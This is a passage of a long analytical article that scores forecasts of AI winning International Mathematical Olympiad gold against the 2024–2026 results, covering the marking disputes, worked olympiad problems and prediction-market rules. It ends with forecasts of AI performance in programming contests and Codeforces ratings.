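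Forecasters on Metaculus predicted when an AI would win gold. Steinhardt cited their median in 2023, when it was 2028. According to a list that the X user JGalt posted after the 2025 results, the median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The crowd expected a wait of 22 years in 2021 and five years in 2023, but the actual waits were four and two years.

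In 2023 a LessWrong user bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, $500 that an AI would win gold by 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed to judge any dispute. The user thought people would have no fundamental advantage left once AI could beat them at mathematics. He or she wanted sceptics to commit to their views beforehand so that they would notice if they were surprised. The July 2025 results met the terms of the bet.

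The people who built one of the winning systems had not expected a gold medal by 2025 either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad effort, had been Steinhardt's doctoral student. In 2021 Steinhardt asked him to forecast the best MATH score for July 2025, and Wei said 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that his colleague Noam Brown asked him in his first week at OpenAI when a model would win olympiad gold, and that he thought 2025 was very unlikely. Brown says in the same interview that he discussed a bet with another OpenAI researcher about two months before the contest. The researcher would have accepted two-to-one odds against a gold, which implies a probability below one third, but didn't want to bet against the team.

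### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024 with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver. As Luong and Lockhart acknowledge, experts first had to translate the problems from ordinary language into formal languages such as Lean, and translate the proofs back. The systems also needed two to three days of computation. Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed that the contest's time limits would apply, so even a gold won this way might not have settled their question.

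A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | Unreleased reasoning model |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Form of the problems | Formal languages, after translation by experts | Official text | Official text |
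| Time | Two to three days | Contest time | Contest time |

Google's 2025 system was a language model that explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them before answering. It worked in ordinary mathematical English from start to finish. Google had trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

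Three researchers at OpenAI prepared for the contest in a final push of about two months, building on the work of larger teams. They chose not to use Lean because they wanted methods that would also work on other tasks where a computer can't easily check the answer. Their model reasoned for hours and used parallel computation, but they kept most of the details private. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools.

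Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, for which OpenAI's model gave no answer. Their score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, which 67 of the 630 students reached. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, but the forecasts were about whether AI would win a gold medal.

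### Who marked the proofs

Both scores were exactly at the threshold, so one lost point on any of the five proofs would have meant a silver medal instead of gold. The result depended on strict and consistent marking.

The contest's official markers, called coordinators, follow an elaborate marking procedure, which Chen (2025) describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators for each problem first try to solve it themselves, then write a scheme that fixes how many points each partial result earns. After reading the scripts, they meet each national team's leader, who makes the best honest case for the students, while the coordinators try to hold every country to the same standard. Chen marked the third problem in 2025, when the scheme was harsh, and several times had to call over the coordinator in charge of the problem to assure a team leader that the scheme really was that strict.

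The marking schemes are confidential, so a company can't simply apply them to its own model. Joseph Myers raised this in late June 2025 on the Lean community's chat site (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He thought developers who wanted a proper comparison with students should already have asked the organisers to let some coordinators mark the AI scripts after finishing the human ones.

Google had such an arrangement. IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points and called the solutions clear and precise. OpenAI did not enter officially. It hired former IMO medallists from outside the company to mark its proofs, and the three who marked each proof agreed that it was correct.

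Jackson (2025), in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, reports that Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that nobody could verify OpenAI's claim to a gold medal because its markers had not used the official guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection is reasonable. A former medallist can tell whether a proof is complete, but not, without the guidelines, whether the coordinators had decided to deduct a point for some small omission.

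Some of the contest's staff were also sceptical of the word "official". In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped set and mark the problems, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that checking with one or two markers is very different from submitting work through channels that everyone in charge has endorsed. After the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company had approached markers at dinner with laptops and asked them to grade its model's solutions immediately. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes similar requests and adds that no formal rules governed AI participation that year. Neither account names the company. A check at a party involves no marking scheme, team leader or consultation among coordinators. Dolinar's public statement suggests that Google's marking was more thorough.

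The dispute matters less than it might because both companies published their proofs. One reader in the discussion under the coordinator's post examined the answers to three of the problems and expected them all to get full marks. OpenAI's were wordy and strangely written, and one made no progress for a while, but the reader still found a valid proof in each.

Nobody outside the companies verified how the models produced the proofs. Google noted in its announcement that the IMO reviewed only the submitted answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing power, whether any human took part or whether the results were reproducible.

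Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, illustrated why these conditions matter by imagining changes to the human contest. A team would do much better if its leader gave the students several days, rewrote the problems in a more convenient form, let all six students work together, or submitted only their best attempts. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if it had no good solution. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had extra time and rewritten problems in 2024, and the 2025 models had something like a team working in parallel. Quiet withdrawal is harder to rule out because companies can keep failed attempts private, whereas the IMO publishes even scores of zero.

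These doubts are serious for comparing the models with each other or with students, but less so for scoring the forecasts. Christiano and Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI could win gold in the time allowed, and had set no limit on computing power or the number of parallel attempts. The result would change only if both companies had misreported the time or the amount of human help.

### How the probabilities score

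One of Christiano's readers opened a Manifold market on the outcome. People trade in play money on Manifold, and the price serves as a probability. The price started well above both men's forecasts, and an early trader reported bringing it down from 58% to 40%. It rose to 69% in July 2024 on news of the silver medal, but Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows it at 45% some time after September 2024.

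The table scores each probability on the basis that an AI did win gold by the end of 2025.

| Forecaster | Probability | Brier score | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| A reader of Christiano's post | 30% | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| Manifold traders, early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 1.3 |
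| Manifold traders, after September 2024 | 45% | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Every forecast in the table scored worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of one bit. The 2023 Metaculus crowd also did worse, because its median of 2028 implies a probability below 50% of a gold medal by the end of 2025.

The superforecasters and the domain experts have nearly the same Brier score. On the log score, the experts lead by 1.9 bits, which means they gave the actual outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying this by their lead of about 2.3 to one on MATH would give nearly nine to one if the two outcomes were independent, but they are not.

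The early Manifold traders did better than either of the well-known forecasters, but a price on a market with almost four years to run is an unreliable forecast. Traders don't like to tie up their funds for that long, so a price that many of them think is wrong can persist. The trader who pushed the price down to 40% complained about this at the time.

Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8), or one bit, from the gold, as Christiano had calculated in advance. Without a gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13, for an expected gain of 0.05 bits. Christiano, who put the chance of a gold at 8%, could expect to gain 0.04 bits.

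One reader converted the bet into money. In this version, each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, which is odds of nine to one. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky 963.

Christiano first wrote that anyone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if an AI won gold. Another reader thought 1.05 times as much would be more sensible, and said that a gold in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark to a footnote. The gold came in 2025, at the last of the four contests.

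Yudkowsky could have earned more credit by committing to a higher number. A forecast of 32% would have earned him two bits. His original forecast was "at least 16%", and Christiano suggested that he publish a higher figure in advance if he believed one. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

When OpenAI announced its result, the Manifold price jumped to 93%. One commenter thought the announcement did not yet meet the bet's standard but came close. The market later resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

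### Different rules, different verdicts

Yudkowsky's first answer in 2021 was about the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that could win gold. He then noticed that its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast count as false even if the technology existed, and limited his forecast to the technical capability. Without that change he would have lost, because neither company had released its model.

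Other people wrote their questions around the stricter rules, and they got different answers from the same two medals.

| Question | What it required | Outcome after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | An AI built before the contest, within contest time | Yes |
| The $500 bet with Vassar | Gold at the most recent olympiad, with closed models allowed | Terms met |
| XPT | Gold by 2025 | Counted as achieved |
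| Manifold, public access | A model that people outside the company could run | No |
| Polymarket | A win recognised by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Traded at 99.9% for no |
| Metaculus | An open-source AI | Still open |

Traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, could bet on whether "any AI" would win gold in 2025. The rules named two sources for deciding the outcome, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows about $1 million in trades and a final price of 99.9 cents for no. A trader who correctly predicted the events of July but bet on yes without reading the rules closely would have lost almost the whole stake. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* similarly relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets to verify the outcome, and a yes share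 cost 30 cents at one point. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which required human time limits but not a public release, was at 52% at one point. The two prices may date from different weeks, but the difference in rules alone is a good reason for a gap between them.

The requirement of public access caused trouble even when open source wasn't required. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) would resolve to yes if the public could get gold-medal solutions from a model available to them at the time of the contest. It resolved to no on 29 July. By then, researchers had solved the same five problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available, but they had given it hints, such as to use induction on the first problem and analytic geometry on the second. With slightly looser wording, the market might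 have resolved to yes.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) remained open after the two golds of July 2025, with a current estimate of 15 August 2026. The median of 2028 that Steinhardt cited appears to come from the same question. The golds did not count under the question's literal terms, so they could not show that 2028 was too late. But Steinhardt presented the date as a forecast for AI in general, and read that way, it was three years too late.

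The rule seems to have had a fairly small effect on the date. At one point, forecasters expected gold from a publicly available language model in January 2026 and from an open-source AI in June 2026 (Metaculus, *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize*, 2023). In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, a specialised model that had reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems (Willison, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, 2025). This open model matched the closed ones about four months after them, but it could not satisfy the Grand Challenge's rule for 2025 because DeepSeek released it after the contest.

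The forecasters' scores depend heavily on the choice of rule. If the answer had been no, the superforecasters' 2.3% would have received a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0005, and Yudkowsky's 16% would have scored 0.03. The ranking of the first four forecasts in the table would have reversed. The capability-based rule is better for judging what people understood about AI progress, because a company's decision to keep a model private has little to do with what the model can do.

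### What the medal was supposed to change

Christiano had also written down in advance how a gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to around 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI moves abruptly from modest to overwhelming ability, from 30% to 50%. A gold would suggest to him that progress depends more on engineering effort and social circumstances than on steady growth in the scale of models. He would also suspect that his ranges on other forecasts were too narrow.

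He expected to learn little about several deeper disagreements. He had never worked on theorem proving and saw his forecast mainly as a test of an intuition about the field. The field had attracted little investment, so a sudden advance would not refute his view that progress is gradual where many people compete. He also had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a wrong forecast would not count against extrapolation.

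His planned update on transformative AI, from 25% to 40%, was one bit because it would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. This implies that he thought a gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. Given his overall forecast of 8%, the two probabilities would be 12.8% and 6.4%, which average to 8% when weighted by his 25% and 75%. His planned update on a hard takeoff was slightly larger, at about 1.2 bits.

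He had said that if an AI won gold in some years but not all, and without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less. This is close to what happened, so the 40% is best read as an upper limit on the update he had committed to. A bronze or silver, to which he had loosely given 20%, would not have changed his estimate. If no AI had won gold by the end of 2025, the same arithmetic would have lowered his 25% only to about 23.7%.

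## What the olympiad results of 2025 and 2026 showed about ability

Olympiad papers vary in difficulty from year to year, so the same medal can reflect different abilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that the two AI golds had revealed little about progress, because that year's paper had five problems already within AI's reach, a sixth far beyond it, and none in between.

### The gap in the 2025 paper

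Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates problems in steps of five from 0 (too easy for the contest) to 60, though few get more than 50. A 25 is a medium problem, the easiest kind that might trouble a member of a top team. He expects no country to get full marks on a 40. He calls a 50 "brutal" and expects about five contestants or fewer to solve it. Chen says the ratings are his personal opinion and shouldn't be taken seriously, but the olympiad world respects his judgement.

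| 2025 problem | Subject | Chen's rating | What the Google and OpenAI models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it the way people do |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed |

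The 2025 olympiad had no problem that Chen rated between 25 and 50 for difficulty. Of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024, all but the one in 2001 had at least one problem he rated between 30 and 45. A model that could solve every problem rated up to 25 but none above would therefore have scored 35 points in 2025, the same as a model that could solve every problem up to 45 but none above.

AI systems had already solved problems in that range. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. When MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, gave the 2025 paper to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even this public model solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on two others. It had four tries at each problem, and in each try it wrote 32 solutions and compared them in pairs to pick the best.

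### Why problem 3 was easy and problem 6 was not

Problem 3 concerns functions f that assign a positive whole number to every positive whole number. Such a function is "bonza" if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most c times n for every bonza function f and every n. Because the divisibility condition holds for every a and b, contestants can substitute convenient numbers and learn something about f each time.

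1. Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. If p is a prime, f(p) must therefore be a power of p.
2. Trying primes for a then leaves two possibilities. Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. Suppose that f(p) = 1 for every odd prime, and that some odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n^n, but a quicker contradiction comes from setting a to n and b to r. This shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1, so r does too. Since r also divides r^n, it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
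4. Setting b to 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1. When n is even, that number has exactly two more factors of 2 than n has, so f(n) is at most 4n. When n is odd, f(n) is 1.

The answer is 4, because there is a bonza function with f(4) = 16 that assigns 1 to every odd number and 2 to every even number except 4. OpenAI's model used essentially the same argument for step 3, in oddly clipped English. Chen got up at five in the morning to try the problem and had a full solution by six. He usually feels lucky to solve a third or sixth problem within four and a half hours, so he realised then that the medal thresholds would be high.

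Problem 6 is easy to state. Matilda places rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, without overlaps, so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

Leaving a diagonal uncovered is the obvious arrangement, but it uses more tiles than necessary. Every row needs a strip on each side of its gap, except the first and last rows, which need only one, so the total is 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid, the diagonal takes six tiles, but five are enough if Matilda instead leaves uncovered the second square of the first row and the fourth, first and third squares of the next three rows, respectively. She can then put a 2 by 2 tile in the middle and surround it with four 1 by 2 tiles. On the full grid, a pattern built on the same idea needs only 2,112 tiles. A contestant has to discover the pattern and then prove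 that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which is much harder still.

According to Epoch AI, no language model found even the right number. The students found the problem nearly as hard. Five of them got full marks, so they must have solved it, but Chen notes that everyone from 9th to 90th place had essentially solved the other five problems, and 45 students tied on 35 points. Like dozens of students, the AI models had solved the other five problems but not this one.

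### Was anything new?

Epoch AI's argument is weak where it relies on Chen's ratings, which describe difficulty for well-trained students rather than for models. No public model solved problem 1 in MathArena's test, although Chen rates it the easiest on the paper. The problem involves lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that, in all but the smallest case, one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen covers this step in one sentence, while the Google and OpenAI models, which seem to lack this spatial intuition, proved it with paragraphs of algebra.

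Public models did better on a problem rated 25 than on one rated 5, and the two gold-winning models could do something the public ones could not. Epoch AI suspected that finding the algebraic detour only took more time. That may well be right, but it means that "no harder than before" describes difficulty for people more than difficulty for machines.

Epoch AI's forecast had also been too cautious. Before the contest, it gave a 5% chance that a language model would find a genuinely creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Two language models solved problem 3. Taken literally, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and 4.3 bits of surprise, worse than Christiano's 8% on the gold medal. Epoch AI had assumed that problem 3 would be hard, as it usually is. Across the contests from 2000 to 2024, Chen gave problem 3 a difficulty rating as low as 25 only twice. The miss reflects the choice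 of problems more than a sudden jump in ability, as Epoch AI also said of the medals.

Epoch AI conceded that the models' reliability was new. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Earlier language models had done well on problems with short answers, where a computer can check each attempt during training, but had often written faulty proofs. On the US national olympiad a few months earlier, the best public models could solve only two of the six problems. Proofs in ordinary language can't be checked automatically, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. A model that has learned to meet that standard might also learn to meet standards in other fields where experts can recognise good work but a program can't.

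Five correct proofs are a small sample. A model that gets each proof right 80% of the time would get all five right about a third of the time, and two such models would both do so about one time in ten. Google's system also explored several solutions in parallel before it answered, so its single submission was not a single attempt. The result partly showed that a model could combine or choose among its own drafts without a human telling it which was sound.

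### Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. This forecast bears more directly on ability than his forecast of a gold medal, and it covered the same four olympiads under the same conditions. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but he chose to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 would count as the hardest.

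Christiano wrote the exceptions because some problems are hard for students but easy for machines. One reader objected that the exceptions were too narrow. The third problem in 2005, an inequality in three variables, has a one-line proof if a program can search for the right sum of squares. Christiano conceded the point. He guessed that there might be a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the designated problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it, which together come to 5%, more than his whole forecast.

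Another reader, an IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought Christiano had underestimated the gap between winning gold and solving the hardest problem. The reader wrote that an AI with specialised solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equation might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its combinatorics problem, number 6. The 2025 models did score 35 and fail on a combinatorics problem, but they were language models rather than collections of specialised solvers.

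Chen's subjects and ratings make it possible to apply Christiano's rule to each year.

| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Designated problem | Solved by an AI in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Number theory, 40 | Combinatorics, 40 | 6 | No known case |
| 2023 | Algebra, 30 | Geometry, 45 | 3 | No known case |
| 2024 | Combinatorics, 45 | Algebra, 40 | 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory, 25 | Combinatorics, 50 | 6 | No |

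The rule matters most in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule designates problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Chen also rates problem 3 as harder. AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 would not have counted in any case, because it took extra days of computation.

AlphaProof's proof also supports Christiano's reason for the exception. Problem 6 asked contestants to show that any function with one property must also have another. According to Epoch AI, people do this by establishing a series of general facts about the function. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, in what amounts to a long and tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide resembles AlphaProof's proof.

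Christiano's 4% therefore earns a Brier score of 0.0016 and 0.06 bits of surprise. If he had named problem 6 and allowed extra time, AlphaProof's proof would have given him 4.6 bits. He deserves some credit for a rule that tracked difficulty better than the problem's number did, but little for the low probability, since a forecast of 20% would have given him only 0.3 bits. His good score here does not offset the 3.6 bits from the gold medal. The two outcomes fit his view that a machine could get lucky with a medal while the hardest problems remained out of reach, and those problems did remain out of reach for one more year.

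### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai in July. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social-media firm RedNote (Xiaohongshu), soon announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that seven of the 666 students also scored 42.

According to their announcements, the companies received the problems after the students had finished, and had to return their solutions within a set time. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions, which would make the marking more official than the marking of OpenAI's solutions in 2025. As in 2025, graders could check the proofs but not how the systems had produced them.

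The two systems were quite different. 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei entered at the IMO's invitation with an agent built specially for competitions. The agent translated problems into a formal representation, could recheck intermediate results, and could use outside tools, which students do not have, for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. RedNote entered a language model, dots-note-3.0. According to Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, it was still in beta, was the lightest of three models in its family, and would later become open source.

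A test by Anthropic is more informative about what an ordinary model could do alone. The company gave the six problems to Claude Opus 5, a generally available model, without tools, and it wrote four separate solutions to each. A panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts then marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each seven points.

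Anthropic ran this test itself, and an AI model wrote the marking schemes, although the company checked them against published solutions. The human marks are a useful safeguard because the experts did not simply receive the best of four attempts. The repeated attempts are also better evidence of reliability than the single submissions of 2025. If the attempts were independent, 24 successes out of 24 would make a failure rate above about 12% unlikely. One attempt ran out of space at 256,000 tokens, and Anthropic reran it with the model set to think less.

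Other tests suggest that the ability was already widespread. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported on LinkedIn that all four got full marks. *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-tool company Cline, describes a test of eight models whose graders did not know which model wrote each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, scored 30 points, one more than the threshold for gold. Cline warns that small changes, such as a different prompt or another attempt, can affect such scores, and a one-point margin could easily disappear. The full marks are more reliable because they come from several companies' systems and, in Anthropic's case, from repeated attempts.

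### Were the 2026 problems harder?

Epoch AI's complaint about 2025 would also apply to 2026 if the 2026 exam had been easy. Chen (2026) solves all six problems in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* but does not rate their difficulty. The students' results give a rough indication. The threshold for gold fell from 35 points to 29, so the exam as a whole was probably harder for them. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* shows that the US team, which came second, earned 27 of a possible 42 points on problem 3, 28 on problem 2 and 30 on problem 6. Only two of its six members fully solved problem 3.

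None of the 2026 problems seems to have been as hard as the 2025 tiling problem. At least seven students solved every problem, and four Americans solved problem 6. The hardest 2026 problems probably rate between 30 and 45 in difficulty, a range in which the 2025 exam had no problems.

Unlike its predecessor, Problem 3 also had an obvious approach that didn't work. Liu Bang and Xiang Yu divide a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, and then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Solvers must find how much Liu can be sure of getting.

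If each player has one mark, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1 to 2. Xiang's best reply is to halve the longer piece, which leaves three equal pieces, and Liu gets two of them. In general, Liu should make each piece twice as long as the one before, which guarantees Liu a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). The hard part is proving that Xiang can always hold Liu to that share. Chen describes a common failed approach in which Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or trims it to match the other. He gives a stick in five pieces on which every version of this approach fails.

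His own proof compares groups of pieces. Liu's marks create n + 1 pieces, which can form 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one. Each group's total length is between 0 and 1, so two of the groups must differ in length by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang can set aside any pieces these two groups share, line up the groups side by side, and cut them so that their pieces match in pairs, apart from that small difference. He halves every other piece. Each player then gets one piece from every pair, so Liu's lead can be no larger than the difference.

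To find this argument, a solver has to abandon a plausible plan and think of comparing whole groups. Substituting a few numbers is not enough. By Epoch AI's standard, full marks in 2026 are therefore better evidence of ability than the 2025 gold medals, although only a close reading of the models' proofs could show how the models reached their solutions.

### Which meaning of "superhuman"?

The medal tables allow a fairly exact comparison between AI models and contestants. The IMO's *Results* lists 58 gold medallists in 2024, when the threshold was 29 points, so all 58 beat the 28 points scored by AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry. For 2025 it lists 72 gold medallists (some early reports gave 67). Of these, 45 scored 35 points, the same as the AI models, and the other 27 scored higher.

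| Year | Best AI score | Students with a higher score | Students with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28, with extra time | 58 of 609 | – |
| 2025 | 35 | 27 of 630 | 45 |
| 2026 | 42 | 0 of 666 | 7 |

All three results were superhuman in the weakest sense, since most people could not solve one of the easier problems. The 2025 models outscored about 89% of the contestants, which puts them near the "expert" level in *Levels of AGI* if the contestants count as the skilled population. In 2026 the best systems outscored about 99% and tied with the rest. No system could have met the strictest definition that year, because seven students had perfect scores and could not be outscored.

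Steinhardt's forecast concerned professional mathematicians, whom the olympiad does not test, but there is some indirect evidence of how hard they would find it. Epoch AI notes that the third and sixth problems are sometimes very difficult even for professionals, and Chen's account of his own attempts suggests that few people of any age could count on solving all six in nine hours. By July 2026, AI was therefore probably superhuman by the professional standard at timed problems of this kind. Olympiad problems are known to have short solutions because the organisers have already found them, whereas a mathematician working on an open question may spend years trying to prove something false.

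## Forecasts of superhuman contest programming

Programming contests resemble mathematical olympiads, except that a computer marks the entries. Contestants work out an algorithm (a step-by-step method) for each problem and submit a program, which the judging software runs on hidden test cases with strict limits on time and memory. Nobody has to decide whether an argument is complete, so disputes about AI results in these contests are mostly about the conditions under which the systems competed.

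In 2023, Steinhardt cited as evidence that AlphaCode was about level with the median Codeforces competitor, along with a Metaculus forecast of an 80% score on the APPS problem set in 2027. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode and its successor, AlphaCode 2, worked by writing up to a million candidate programs for each problem and then choosing ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as the original and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

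### The forecast for APPS

The APPS forecast appears to come from Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which asks when an AI will solve that share of contest problems on its first try. The question was still open in October 2025. Its median was then 26 May 2027, the same year Steinhardt had cited, even though AI systems had since come sixth in one of the world's leading programming contests and first in another.

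Forecasters were probably now predicting whether anyone would publish a score on APPS as well as how capable models would be. The question can resolve only if someone runs a strong model on that benchmark and publishes the result, and developers had moved on to other tests. OpenAI's 2025 paper gives results for Codeforces, an olympiad and two collections of software tasks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for NVIDIA's models on two contests and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a newer set of contest problems. Neither paper reports a score on APPS.

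Fewer than ten people answered a Metaculus question about the best first-try score on the benchmark's introductory problems, which are its easiest. Their median forecast was too high for one year (11.9%, against a best score of 7.1%) and too low for a later year (42.5%, against 54.5%).

Without a result, a forecast of 2027 can't be scored. The missing results are probably not a random sample, because developers often drop a benchmark once their models do well on it. Unresolved questions are then more likely to be ones where progress was fast, so counting only resolved questions makes cautious forecasters look more accurate than they were.

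The nearest substitute gives mixed results. Ficek and colleagues gave several open models one attempt at each problem. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, which would have met the 80% standard several months before the Metaculus median. The best model on the 2025 world finals for university teams solved 69.6% of the problems, and the best on the 2025 olympiad for school students earned 66% of the points. "Competition-level" covers a wide range of difficulty, so whether the forecast succeeded depends on which part of that range is used.

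### How a Codeforces rating works

Ratings avoid some of this trouble because they compare a system with people rather than with a fixed set of problems. Codeforces gives each user a number that goes up or down after every contest. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, described the system as very close to the Elo ratings used in chess. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

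P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A lead of 200 points gives the higher-rated contestant about a 76% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

For example, two OpenAI systems have estimated ratings of 2724 and 2214. The exponent is (2214 − 2724)/400 = −1.275, and 10 to that power is about 0.053, so the higher-rated system's chance of finishing ahead is 1/1.053, or about 95%.

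Because a contest has hundreds of entrants, the site combines these probabilities into an expected place for each contestant, which is one plus the sum of everyone else's chances of beating them. In an example from Codeforces, the user tourist, rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7. The user Petr, rated 3029, had a 6% chance of beating tourist and so added 0.06 to that figure. Contestants gain rating points if they place better than expected and lose points if they place worse.

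The Codeforces rating system is practical, with little theory behind it. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) notes that Codeforces designed its own method, including some ad hoc adjustments, and never published it academically. This matters little for ranking regular contestants but more for rating an AI, which usually has no contest history, so its developer has to estimate a rating from simulated contests.

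### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI simulated 12 contests from Codeforces' top division. The original contests were held between December 2023 and August 2024, after its models' training data ended. OpenAI worked out where each model would have placed, then looked for the rating that made those placings most likely.

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
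| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
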